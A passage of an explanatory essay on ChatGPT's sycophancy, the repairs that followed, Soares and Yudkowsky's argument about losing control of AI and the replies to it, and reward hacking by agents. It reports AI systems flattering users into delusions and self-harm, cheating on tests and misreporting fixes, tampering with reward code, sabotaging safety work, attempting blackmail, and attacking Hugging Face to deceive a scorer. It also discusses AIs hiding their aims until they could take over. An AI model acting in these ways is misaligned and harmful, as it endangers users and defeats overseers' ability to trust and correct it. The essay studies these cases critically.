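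Lu and colleagues also tried a repair called activation capping. If the normal range on the axis is from 4 to 8 and a reply would fall at 1, the program adds 3 along the axis and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. This made harmful and bizarre replies rarer without reducing the models' abilities. It would not fix all sycophancy, because an assistant can flatter someone in its first reply, before it has drifted.

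OpenAI has also tried to help ChatGPT recognise when a harmless-looking request means something else because of what the user wrote earlier, perhaps in another chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes when a conversation raises a serious concern. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time in later conversations.

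OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 per cent when the subject was suicide or self-harm, and by 16 per cent when the danger was to other people. If the first figure is a relative rise in the share of safe responses, at most two thirds were safe before, since the share can't exceed 100 per cent. These tests were probably harder than the ones behind the 95 per cent claim of October 2025, because OpenAI designed them for cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. The other possibility is that the models had become worse. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39 per cent for self-harm and 52 per cent for harm to others.

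### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that Altman announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours later, according to Tangermann in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. Users found GPT-5 cold and its answers short, and some said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Later that month, OpenAI said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

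Some of the complaints came from people who were not attached to GPT-4o. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, had evaluators compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o. Surge AI summarised GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional".

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Only weeks after the update for people in distress, managers were again under pressure to raise daily return, one of the measures on which HH had beaten its rivals. OpenAI could meet the goal without flattery, for instance by making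 ChatGPT faster or more accurate.

OpenAI also let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". People who dislike flattery can use this to avoid it, but those most at risk from it may well choose the friendliest setting.

User preferences can also influence which model answers. GPT-5 has a router, a program that sends each question to a faster or slower model. OpenAI trains the router partly on which responses people prefer and when they switch models. The company has not reported whether this affects how much ChatGPT flatters people.

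OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT for six months after the company had a less sycophantic replacement, and withdrew it in February 2026.

### Whether a warmer model has to be less accurate

A model could in principle be both kind and frank. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, tested what happens when developers train for warmth alone. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four openly available models on the rewritten replies.

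The warm models gave more wrong answers to questions about medicine, general knowledge, common myths and conspiracy theories. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and about 11 when the user stated a false belief. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

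To check whether the extra training had caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Using the system prompt to ask a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The models in this experiment became more sycophantic even though nobody rewarded them for agreeing with users and the training examples were supposed to be accurate. Perhaps this happened because warmth in human writing often goes with avoiding contradiction. A company that removed thumbs-up ratings from its training could therefore bring back some of the flattery by making the model's tone warmer.

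Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They did not test GPT-5, so their results can't show whether OpenAI's changes in August 2025 made it less accurate.

### How fast the repairs came

OpenAI removed HH in five days because it had an earlier version ready. It took another 100 days to replace the restored GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default, and 57 more to release the update meant to address delusions and emotional reliance. Safety summaries followed in May 2026, more than a year after HH.

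The evidence of a lasting repair is strongest for the extreme flattery of April 2025, since outsiders also found GPT-5 much less likely than GPT-4o to endorse delusions. Milder flattery continued. In spring 2026, Claude was still sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships, and the newer models that Anthropic tested were less sycophantic but still had the problem.

Chatbots' behaviour in long conversations also improved, but almost all the evidence comes from the companies' own tests. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant cover self-harm and violence but not dependence, delusions or ordinary flattery. They therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT stayed as frank as GPT-5 was at release, before users complained that it was cold.

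## The argument that these cases warn of losing control over more capable AI

In September 2025, Nate Soares told The Guardian that Adam Raine's death was a warning about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at every mental task. He believed the case exposed fundamental problems with controlling the technology (Milmo, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*, 2025). Soares said that ChatGPT's creators had not wanted or intended what it did, and called the case "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" if AIs became smarter (Health Tech World, *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert*, 2025). He assumed that ChatGPT had driven Raine to suicide, which OpenAI denies.

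That month Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give a fuller version of the argument in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five steps:

1. A chatbot can say correctly how to treat a vulnerable person and then treat that person quite differently.
2. Developers tried to stop this behaviour and failed for months.
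3. Training therefore gives models drives that are only loosely tied to what developers wanted.
4. Patches will suppress the visible symptom and leave those drives in place.
5. In a far more capable AI, such drives would be catastrophic.

A "drive" here is a tendency to steer towards certain outcomes, whether or not the model feels anything. Soares and Yudkowsky are worried because the behaviour went against the developers' wishes and was hard to correct. Their argument is not that chatbots do some harm now and so will do more later, and they point out that chatbots have also helped to diagnose illnesses that had stumped doctors.

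A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* reaches the same conclusion more quickly, asking what hope there is of controlling advanced AI if developers can't reliably stop a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old to kill himself.

### Chatbots that can describe the harm they do

If someone asks ChatGPT whether to tell a man on the edge of psychosis that he is a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe, it will advise against it and explain why. Soares and Yudkowsky compare ChatGPT to a man called John. He agrees that this kind of flattery inflames psychosis and that inflaming psychosis is bad, but he still flatters his friends this way when they are close to psychosis. Soares and Yudkowsky would urge anyone thinking of giving John enormous power not to do it, whatever the reason for his conduct and however many other people he helps.

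They use John to answer the objection that a few hundred sad stories of psychosis prove little about its cause. By their figures, ChatGPT had almost 200 million daily users in August 2025, and about 3 per cent of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, so about six million of those users would have one with or without a chatbot. But John's conduct would be bad even if all his friends had been about to break down anyway. The argument therefore depends only on the transcripts, which are much better evidence than anything yet published on whether chatbots cause psychosis.

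John differs from a chatbot in one important way, because we assume that a man who says one thing and does another still remembers what he said. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky allow that ChatGPT might in some sense lose access to its knowledge six hours into a conversation with someone close to psychosis. They also allow that it might be pursuing something other than the user's good, such as a certain upbeat tone in the user's replies. They think the more likely explanation is a mixture of influences too peculiar to guess.

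Allan Brooks's case fits the loss of access fairly well. He escaped his delusion partly by asking a second chatbot, which had not been part of the earlier conversation and quickly identified the first one's claims as ungrounded. Journalists at The New York Times then tested the second chatbot and found that it could behave the same way as the first. So a chatbot that judges someone else's conversation soundly can still make the same mistakes in its own. In Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis, emotional conversations moved models away from their usual manner as an assistant, which suggests how this might happen.

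The harm to the user is the same either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. Losing access to knowledge is a failure of skill, which developers may reduce as models get better at handling long conversations. A drive towards something else could persist despite that improvement, and a more skilful model would pursue it more effectively. To tell the two apart, researchers could interrupt a delusional spiral, ask the model whether its last ten replies were good for the user, and then let the conversation continue. Forgetting would be a poor explanation if the model answered correctly and then went straight back to praising the user's discovery.

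### Four months of attempted repairs

Soares and Yudkowsky were writing in August 2025, about four months after OpenAI released version HH. By then OpenAI had changed the system prompt, promised to refine its training and released GPT-5. They cite an essay that found it was still easy in July to get chatbots to encourage delusions, and they report that ChatGPT was still flattering users on 19 August. They conclude that OpenAI, under public embarrassment, had made sustained efforts to stop this behaviour and failed.

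The evidence that the problem persisted is stronger than the evidence of sustained efforts to fix it. For most of those months, ChatGPT's users were talking to GG, the earlier sycophantic version that OpenAI had restored. Much of the delay was the time OpenAI took to build a replacement. On 19 August, GPT-5 had been out for less than two weeks, and in OpenAI's own test it had cut sycophantic replies by more than half.

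Another explanation is that companies did not try very hard to prevent these harms. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan says in Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* that chatbot companies will have little incentive to discourage overuse, because they want more engagement. A complaint by lawyers for Adam Raine's parents, quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*, alleges that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his self-destructive thoughts. If so, his case isn't an example of developers losing control.

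A fault that hurts sales is a better test of developers' ability to control their models. Customers do not want a coding program that cheats on its tests, so its maker has a strong commercial reason to stop the cheating. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding problems in early 2025. One user, Andrew Marble, said that when he caught it and pointed out the problem, it did the same thing again while claiming to have fixed it. Soares and Yudkowsky also mention jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Companies have worked for years to prevent them, but skilled users often find one within hours of a model's release.

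Jailbreaks are a harder case than flattery because people search for them on purpose. Marble wasn't trying to make Claude cheat, and Anthropic had nothing to gain from the cheating. Although the cheating did nobody any serious harm, his experience is therefore better evidence than ChatGPT's flattery that developers sometimes can't remove a fault even when they want to.

### Alien drives, human drives and the wrong reward

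Soares and Yudkowsky say that six cases are what they would expect if AIs had "alien drives". Two are ChatGPT's sycophancy and the delusions of its users. In a third, an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail in tests. In a fourth, several companies' models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario in order to avoid an update. The other two are Claude's cheating on code and Grok, xAI's chatbot, praising Hitler in 2025. Joe Carlsmith examines the worry in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Training might produce strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards, and those drives might lead to very different behavior in unfamiliar situations or more powerful systems.

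Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that every item on the list is distinctly human. People flatter, cheat and blackmail, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people. They are not neutral, because they run an AI company, Mechanize, whose critics say that its work will destroy the world. But models do learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their flattery can be explained without supposing that they have alien minds.

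In a reply to their essay, a reader who signs as S.K. points out that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit, which is harder to trace to ordinary human motives. S.K. also doubts that human drives in an AI would be reassuring, since ordinary people took part in the crimes of Nazi Germany. The second point matters more, because the argument about losing control doesn't depend on AI motives being alien, just as an employee with ordinary human motives can still embezzle.

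A more damaging objection is that the model did what training rewarded. S.K. writes that GPT-4o's reward was biased towards flattery even though the Model Spec forbade it, and presents this as support for Soares and Yudkowsky, who claim that "you don't get what you train for". But if the reward favoured flattery and the model flattered people, OpenAI got what it trained for, although it had trained for the wrong thing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes this kind of mistake in a note summarised in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*. Trainers think they are rewarding one behaviour and don't notice that they are also rewarding another.

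Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI's drives to be only loosely tied to its training, partly because of what happened in human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, and one result was a desire for sex. Once people invented birth control, they could satisfy that desire without having children.

Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution is a poor model of how developers train an AI. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns in life, while training directly adjusts every weight in the network. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison. Someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. This argument weakens the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't establish how closely a real model's values follow its training.

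In experiments, training has sometimes had effects that its examples or rewards did not call for. Nobody rewarded the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study for making more errors, or taught Williams and colleagues' advice chatbot to lie about bookings. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, said goodbye more often because the reward for hearts favoured it. None of these experiments shows a model with a lasting goal of its own.

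### Repairs that hide the problem

Soares and Yudkowsky gave companies "a decent chance" of eventually getting AI-induced psychosis under control, and wrote that they would not be surprised to see it mostly solved. They reasoned that the problem damages companies' reputations and that current techniques are good at suppressing visible symptoms. They predicted a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers push one strange behaviour out of sight and another appears.

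The first part of that prediction has held up reasonably well, since GPT-5 was much less likely than GPT-4o to flatter users or endorse their delusions. But the concession makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then explain bad behavior as the result of drives loosely tied to what developers wanted, and good behavior as the result of developers hiding those drives.

Barnett and colleagues call this kind of reasoning unfalsifiable. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and either motive would explain the cookies. Nobody takes the second explanation seriously without a specific sign of a plot. They say people should treat a helpful chatbot the same way. In their view, models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became dramatically more controllable because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed those problems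 in later versions.

Some researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want, go further and argue that this is largely happening already. They say that models have become better at following developers' intentions as developers have applied more reinforcement learning, and that each release tends to cheat less than the one before. They also point out that the reasoning models write out before answering is mostly honest and has not contained plans to take over the world. If models already had that goal but were too weak to achieve it, some sign of it should have appeared in that reasoning.

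Evidence from 2026 makes the trend look less smooth. Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026) reports that researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which users said AI agents had lied to them or disobeyed them. The rate of reports rose almost fivefold in that time. The reports came from posts on X, so part of the rise may reflect more people using agents or complaining about them. OpenAI's own assessment, recorded in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), is harder to dismiss. The company said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved "alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

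A model can also follow instructions better on average and still fail badly in unusual situations. Soares and Yudkowsky think we should look at the unusual situations, because a model whose goal is to help and a model with odd drives would behave alike in ordinary ones. Barnett and colleagues object that we learn little from jailbreaks and other hostile prompts, since nobody has to expose a superintelligence to a stream of inputs chosen to confuse it. This objection is fair for jailbreaks but not for delusional spirals, because the users in those conversations were not trying to break the chatbot, and many of them believed everything it wrote.

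If developers suppressed one bad behaviour and another replaced it, that would not prove that the AI has hidden drives. When Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking chatbot's lies, it began using another trick, as Soares and Yudkowsky would predict. But any trick that hid the chatbot's failure still earned better ratings, so the reward is enough to explain the second trick.

### What greater capability would change

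Soares says that what developers get always differs slightly from what they asked for, and that these differences matter more as an AI gets smarter. In the talk reported by The Tech, he imagined an AI running a social media platform with the task of keeping users happy. It might find artificial users easier to satisfy than real ones, fill the platform with them and eventually use the Sun's energy to make more. A present-day feed with the same fault could not do this, because it can only choose which posts to show.

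Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies supports part of this argument, since a more capable system can optimize a proxy further before reaching a limit. But the theorem doesn't establish that chatbots or later AI systems will relentlessly optimize one fixed proxy.

Soares and Yudkowsky warn against assuming that lessons from chatbots will carry over to superintelligence, because developers might find a new algorithm or AIs might redesign themselves. A critic could use this caveat against them by arguing that if chatbots are too different from superintelligence for fixes to be reassuring, their faults may not be alarming either.

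Failing at an easy task can tell us more about a hard one than succeeding does. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but someone who can may still drown in the Channel. A failure is informative in this way only if the hard task includes the difficulty that caused it. Finding a reward that captures what is good for people is likely to remain difficult with more capable systems, but giving too much weight to thumbs-up ratings was a specific mistake that other developers can avoid now that they know about it.

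### Only one try

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky divide the future into a period "Before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a period "After", when it is strong enough to succeed if it tries. They argue that developers can learn from their mistakes and test their methods only Before, but that the methods have to work After. Whether successful repairs are reassuring depends largely on this premise.

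They illustrate the problem with a co-worker named Bob, whom someone is considering making dictator of the country. A trial run as mock dictator of a town would prove little, because the townspeople would be watching Bob and could still beat him up, whereas a real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament. Similarly, developers could try to fool a weak AI into believing it had the chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that has built a real weapon or escape route and understands it in detail.

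Past success may also be a poor guide to new conditions. Newton's physics accurately predicted nearly everything people could test, and one of the few hints that it was wrong was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But anyone who used it to send cargo between stars at close to the speed of light would have missed the target.

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler stresses that Soares and Yudkowsky do not think alignment is impossible. They think developers will get only one attempt. Suppose each attempt to repair a fault has a 70 per cent chance of working. A developer who can try five times has a 99.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of succeeding at least once, while a developer who can try only once has a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

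OpenAI has tried several times to fix ChatGPT's flattery. This history is encouraging if developers of superintelligence can also learn from failure. If they can't, the relevant record is how often OpenAI succeeded on its first attempt. The company had to withdraw HH, a version of ChatGPT, within days of releasing it.

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the alignment researcher Boaz Barak rejects the sharp line between Before and After. He expects AIs to gain abilities gradually, with different skills passing the human level at different times, while people use AI to improve their own defences and research. In his version of the analogy, many generations of Bobs start as interns and move up to run a town and then a province. He finds it highly unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly until they could rule the world. Barak accepts that developers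 could still have "had many shots and missed them all" if they explained away the failures they saw.

Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but that it couldn't take over the world either. They argue that AIs will also spend time in this middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people will be able to observe problems and correct them. Soares and Yudkowsky compare superintelligent AIs to dragons that will roast their captors when fully grown, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slower upbringing would make them safer.

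Yudkowsky answered Barak that gradual progress does not remove the gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". That is true, but it doesn't show how different the two situations are. In the discussion below *A non-review*, one participant notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that the one-try argument doesn't show that moving from Before (when people can survive a failure) to After (when they can't) is riskier than moving the machine.

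Another participant explains how the difference could be large even if progress is gradual. Suppose we could measure AIs' abilities on a scale from 0 to 100, and that AIs with hidden aims learn to conceal them reliably at 40 and can take over at 90. Developers could catch and study such AIs below 40, but from 40 to 90 they would have to trust methods tested only on AIs that were bad at hiding their aims. If AIs didn't learn to hide their aims until 85, the range where methods were untested would be short. If they didn't learn until after 90, attempts at takeover would probably come to light while people could still stop them. The crux is therefore whether AIs learn to hide their aims long before they can take over, rather than how fast progress is. This assumes that some AIs will have aims to hide.

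ChatGPT's flattery is very unlike a hidden aim, since users were posting examples of it almost as soon as OpenAI released HH. Its repair is good evidence that companies can reduce a fault that millions of people can see, but much weaker evidence about faults that show no sign until an AI has the power to act on them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that future warnings will be clear. They compare AI researchers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realizing that mercury is poisoning them.

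Developers may also be able to put off the one try. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that they first build trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability, then have them work on the remaining problems. If a company could run 10,000 copies of its best researchers at ten times human speed, they would do about 8,000 years of one person's work every month. But somebody still has to judge whether those AIs are trustworthy. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear would be a bad researcher for this, because its employers would most like to hear that their next system is safe. Milder sycophancy therefore matters to this plan even if it never harms a user.

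### A comparison in numbers

The dispute over training and drives is between two hypotheses. Soares and Yudkowsky hold that training leaves a model with drives only loosely tied to its reward, which is close to goal misgeneralisation but broader. The other hypothesis is reward misspecification, meaning that OpenAI used the wrong reward and the model learned it faithfully. A superintelligence that faithfully pursued the wrong reward could also be disastrous. But if reward misspecification is the right explanation, a developer who finds the right reward has solved most of the problem, whereas even a perfect reward is not enough if Soares and Yudkowsky are right.

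Bayes' rule can show how the events of 2025 bear on the choice between the hypotheses. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and other people could defend different ones. Each is the chance of an event under one hypothesis, given the events in the rows above it. The odds of H1 start at 1 to 1, and each row multiplies them by the ratio of the event's chance under H1 to its chance under the other hypothesis.

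| Event | Chance under H1 | Chance under H2 | Ratio | Probability of H1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery surges after OpenAI adds a reward that favours it | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% |
| It persists for months after OpenAI starts trying to stop it | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 57% |
| New training then greatly reduces it | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 45% |

The onset favours H2, because a faithful learner should flatter people more when the reward for flattery goes up. Under H1 some strange behaviour was likely, but not necessarily this one at this moment. A faithful learner should also improve soon after its developers correct the reward, so the persistence favours H1 and the repair favours H2. Starting from even odds, multiplying the ratios for the three events gives 0.75 × 1.75 × 0.625 = 0.82. The odds of H1 are then 0.82 to 1, which lowers its probability only slightly, from 50 to 45 per cent.

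The result depends on why OpenAI was slow. If it was slow because it had weak commercial reasons to hurry, or because new models take months to build, the behaviour would have lasted just as long under H2. The ratio in the second row would then be 1, and the final probability of H1 would be 32 per cent.

The result also depends on how likely repair is under H1. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote in advance that companies would probably suppress the symptom. If repair therefore has the same 80 per cent chance under H1 as under H2, the ratio in the third row is 1 and H1 stays at 57 per cent. Repair, the most hopeful evidence in these cases, then doesn't count against H1.

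But protecting H1 in this way also means that a failure to repair the flattery could not have supported it. Under the probabilities in the table, failure had a 50 per cent chance under H1 and a 20 per cent chance under H2, so it would have raised the probability of H1 from 57 to 77 per cent. If repair instead has an 80 per cent chance under H1, failure has a 20 per cent chance under both hypotheses and would have left H1 at 57 per cent. Because an observation can support a hypothesis only if the opposite observation would have counted against it, anyone who would have counted continued flattery in 2026 as further support for H1 must count its decline as evidence against H1.

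Chatbots can therefore support H1 only if it makes some result unlikely. The natural candidate is that correcting the reward in one kind of conversation also removes the fault in kinds that training did not cover. If a model's drives are only loosely tied to its reward, the fault should often remain in those other conversations. If the model learns its reward faithfully, the correction should carry over wherever the same reward would apply.

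The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter users less, but the model still handled most of the hard conversations about delusions badly. Claude became less sycophantic on topics beyond the relationship advice that Anthropic had targeted, but other changes to the model may explain that.

One participant in the *non-review* discussion set a stricter standard when Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change people's expectations. Models would have to almost never fail at safety tasks within their abilities, such as not triggering psychosis, not deleting a codebase and not lying in their written reasoning. That would not change the participant's overall view, but it would make the optimists' plans more believable. Another participant warned that researchers who focus on reducing such failure rates to zero will count every drop as progress.

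Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that a model with almost no failures might be faking good behaviour so that its developers would release it, as they expect smarter AIs to do. But they also write that today's chatbots show no mature strategy for causing as much psychosis as possible, so these chatbots are unlikely to be hiding one. If a fix to one of them also worked across a wide range of conversations its developers had never trained it on, faking would be a weak explanation for the improvement, and H1 should seem less likely.

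## Whether the same failure appears in more capable agents, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Developers reward chatbots partly for answers that people like. They reward agents mainly for finishing tasks, and often use a program to check the work. Flattery doesn't affect such a program, but the program can pass work that it should fail. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers while trying to work out how one such program would score them.

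### From pleasing a person to passing a check

The same model often serves as both a chatbot and an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists tests with simulated users in mental distress alongside tests of whether the models respect warnings during a task.

Suppose a bakery gives an agent monthly accounts that are £212 out, and a program approves the accounts if their two columns agree. The agent can make them agree by finding the missing receipt or by inventing a £212 purchase of flour. The program would approve the invented purchase because it can't detect the error, just as people approve of a flattering chatbot's answer when they can't see what is wrong with it.

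Such checks are often harder to fool than people are, but they work badly when nobody could do the task honestly. Suppose a pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If the receipt is lost for good, admitting defeat scores 0, but inventing a purchase with a 5 per cent chance of passing scores 0.05 on average, so training favours the invention.

The developer could give a reward of 0.1 for admitting defeat. The agent would then earn the most by being honest about the impossible task, but it would also earn more by giving up on a difficult task than by trying, if it had an 8 per cent chance of solving it. To get both honesty and persistence, the developer has to know which tasks are impossible.

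### Experiments in which small misconduct spread

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested whether a model that learns to flatter will go on to do worse things. They trained a model on a series of tasks that each allowed more serious cheating than the last. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it had access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those 45 it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without the earlier training never changed the code in 100,000 attempts.

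The model tampered with its reward in only about one attempt in 730, and the researchers had deliberately designed its training tasks to lead up to tampering step by step. But training the model to stop flattering people, a milder fault, did not fully stop the tampering.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that narrower training could cause harmful behaviour across a wider range of subjects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained security holes without mentioning them. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests said the user wanted insecure code for a security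 class.

Neither experiment used the training that companies give their real products. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming exercises, then trained it on exercises from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12 per cent of the time. RLHF on ordinary conversations then made the model behave well in chat, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent, so a company that tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

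The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating on these exercises was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent, so the instruction gave developers a simple way to limit the spread. The reward was the same with and without the instruction, so the reward alone can't explain how far the misconduct spread. This counts against the view that models simply learn what their reward favours, and it gives some support to Soares and Yudkowsky's view that training has effects only loosely tied to its target.

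This kind of misconduct spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. They also tried changing the learning schedule, but found no version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

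### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

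METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR tests AI systems, and one of its investigators was Ajeya Cotra, who had described the Saints, Sycophants and Schemers in 2021. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in the same report that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent. METR had already reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

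Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

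Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, which OpenAI's version did not do. Their attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores. METR judged that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, though it agrees that many kept going because of what they believed about the scorer.

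METR based its judgement on about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI programs, which they describe as often unreliable. Their account of the agents' motive is still fairly convincing, because the agents constantly wrote about the scorer, both in their reasoning and to one another.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt writes that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer and looked for ways to falsify records of their actions.

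Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another paused after noting that its instructions did not cover real harm to an outside company, but carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Soares and Yudkowsky's John also knows that what he does is wrong, but this agent seems to have made a more ordinary mistake by accepting permission from an agent with no authority to give it. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust instructions of this kind.

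### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI's explanation includes both a bad reward and bad generalisation. Staff later searched the records and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. This is reward misspecification, as with the thumbs-up ratings of April 2025.

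The messages between agents look more like goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes that others carried this habit into tasks they were supposed to do alone. The imagined check on the flags also fits misgeneralisation better. A model that had learned to satisfy scorers might try to satisfy one that didn't exist, but a model that had learned only which actions earn reward would have had no reason to keep going once it had the right answer.

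OpenAI has offered no outside confirmation of these causes. METR's agreement with the company did not cover the causes, and METR has since called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforce such misconduct, The Decoder reports. OpenAI later gave four outside groups access to its models and records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the groups will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's tests capture deception and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

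Carelessness also contributed. OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It calculates that the programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI had research on emotional reliance but did not use it when deciding whether to launch HH.

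Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on before the attack. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. Agents had a new message board by 8 July.

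### Later incidents and a model that OpenAI held back

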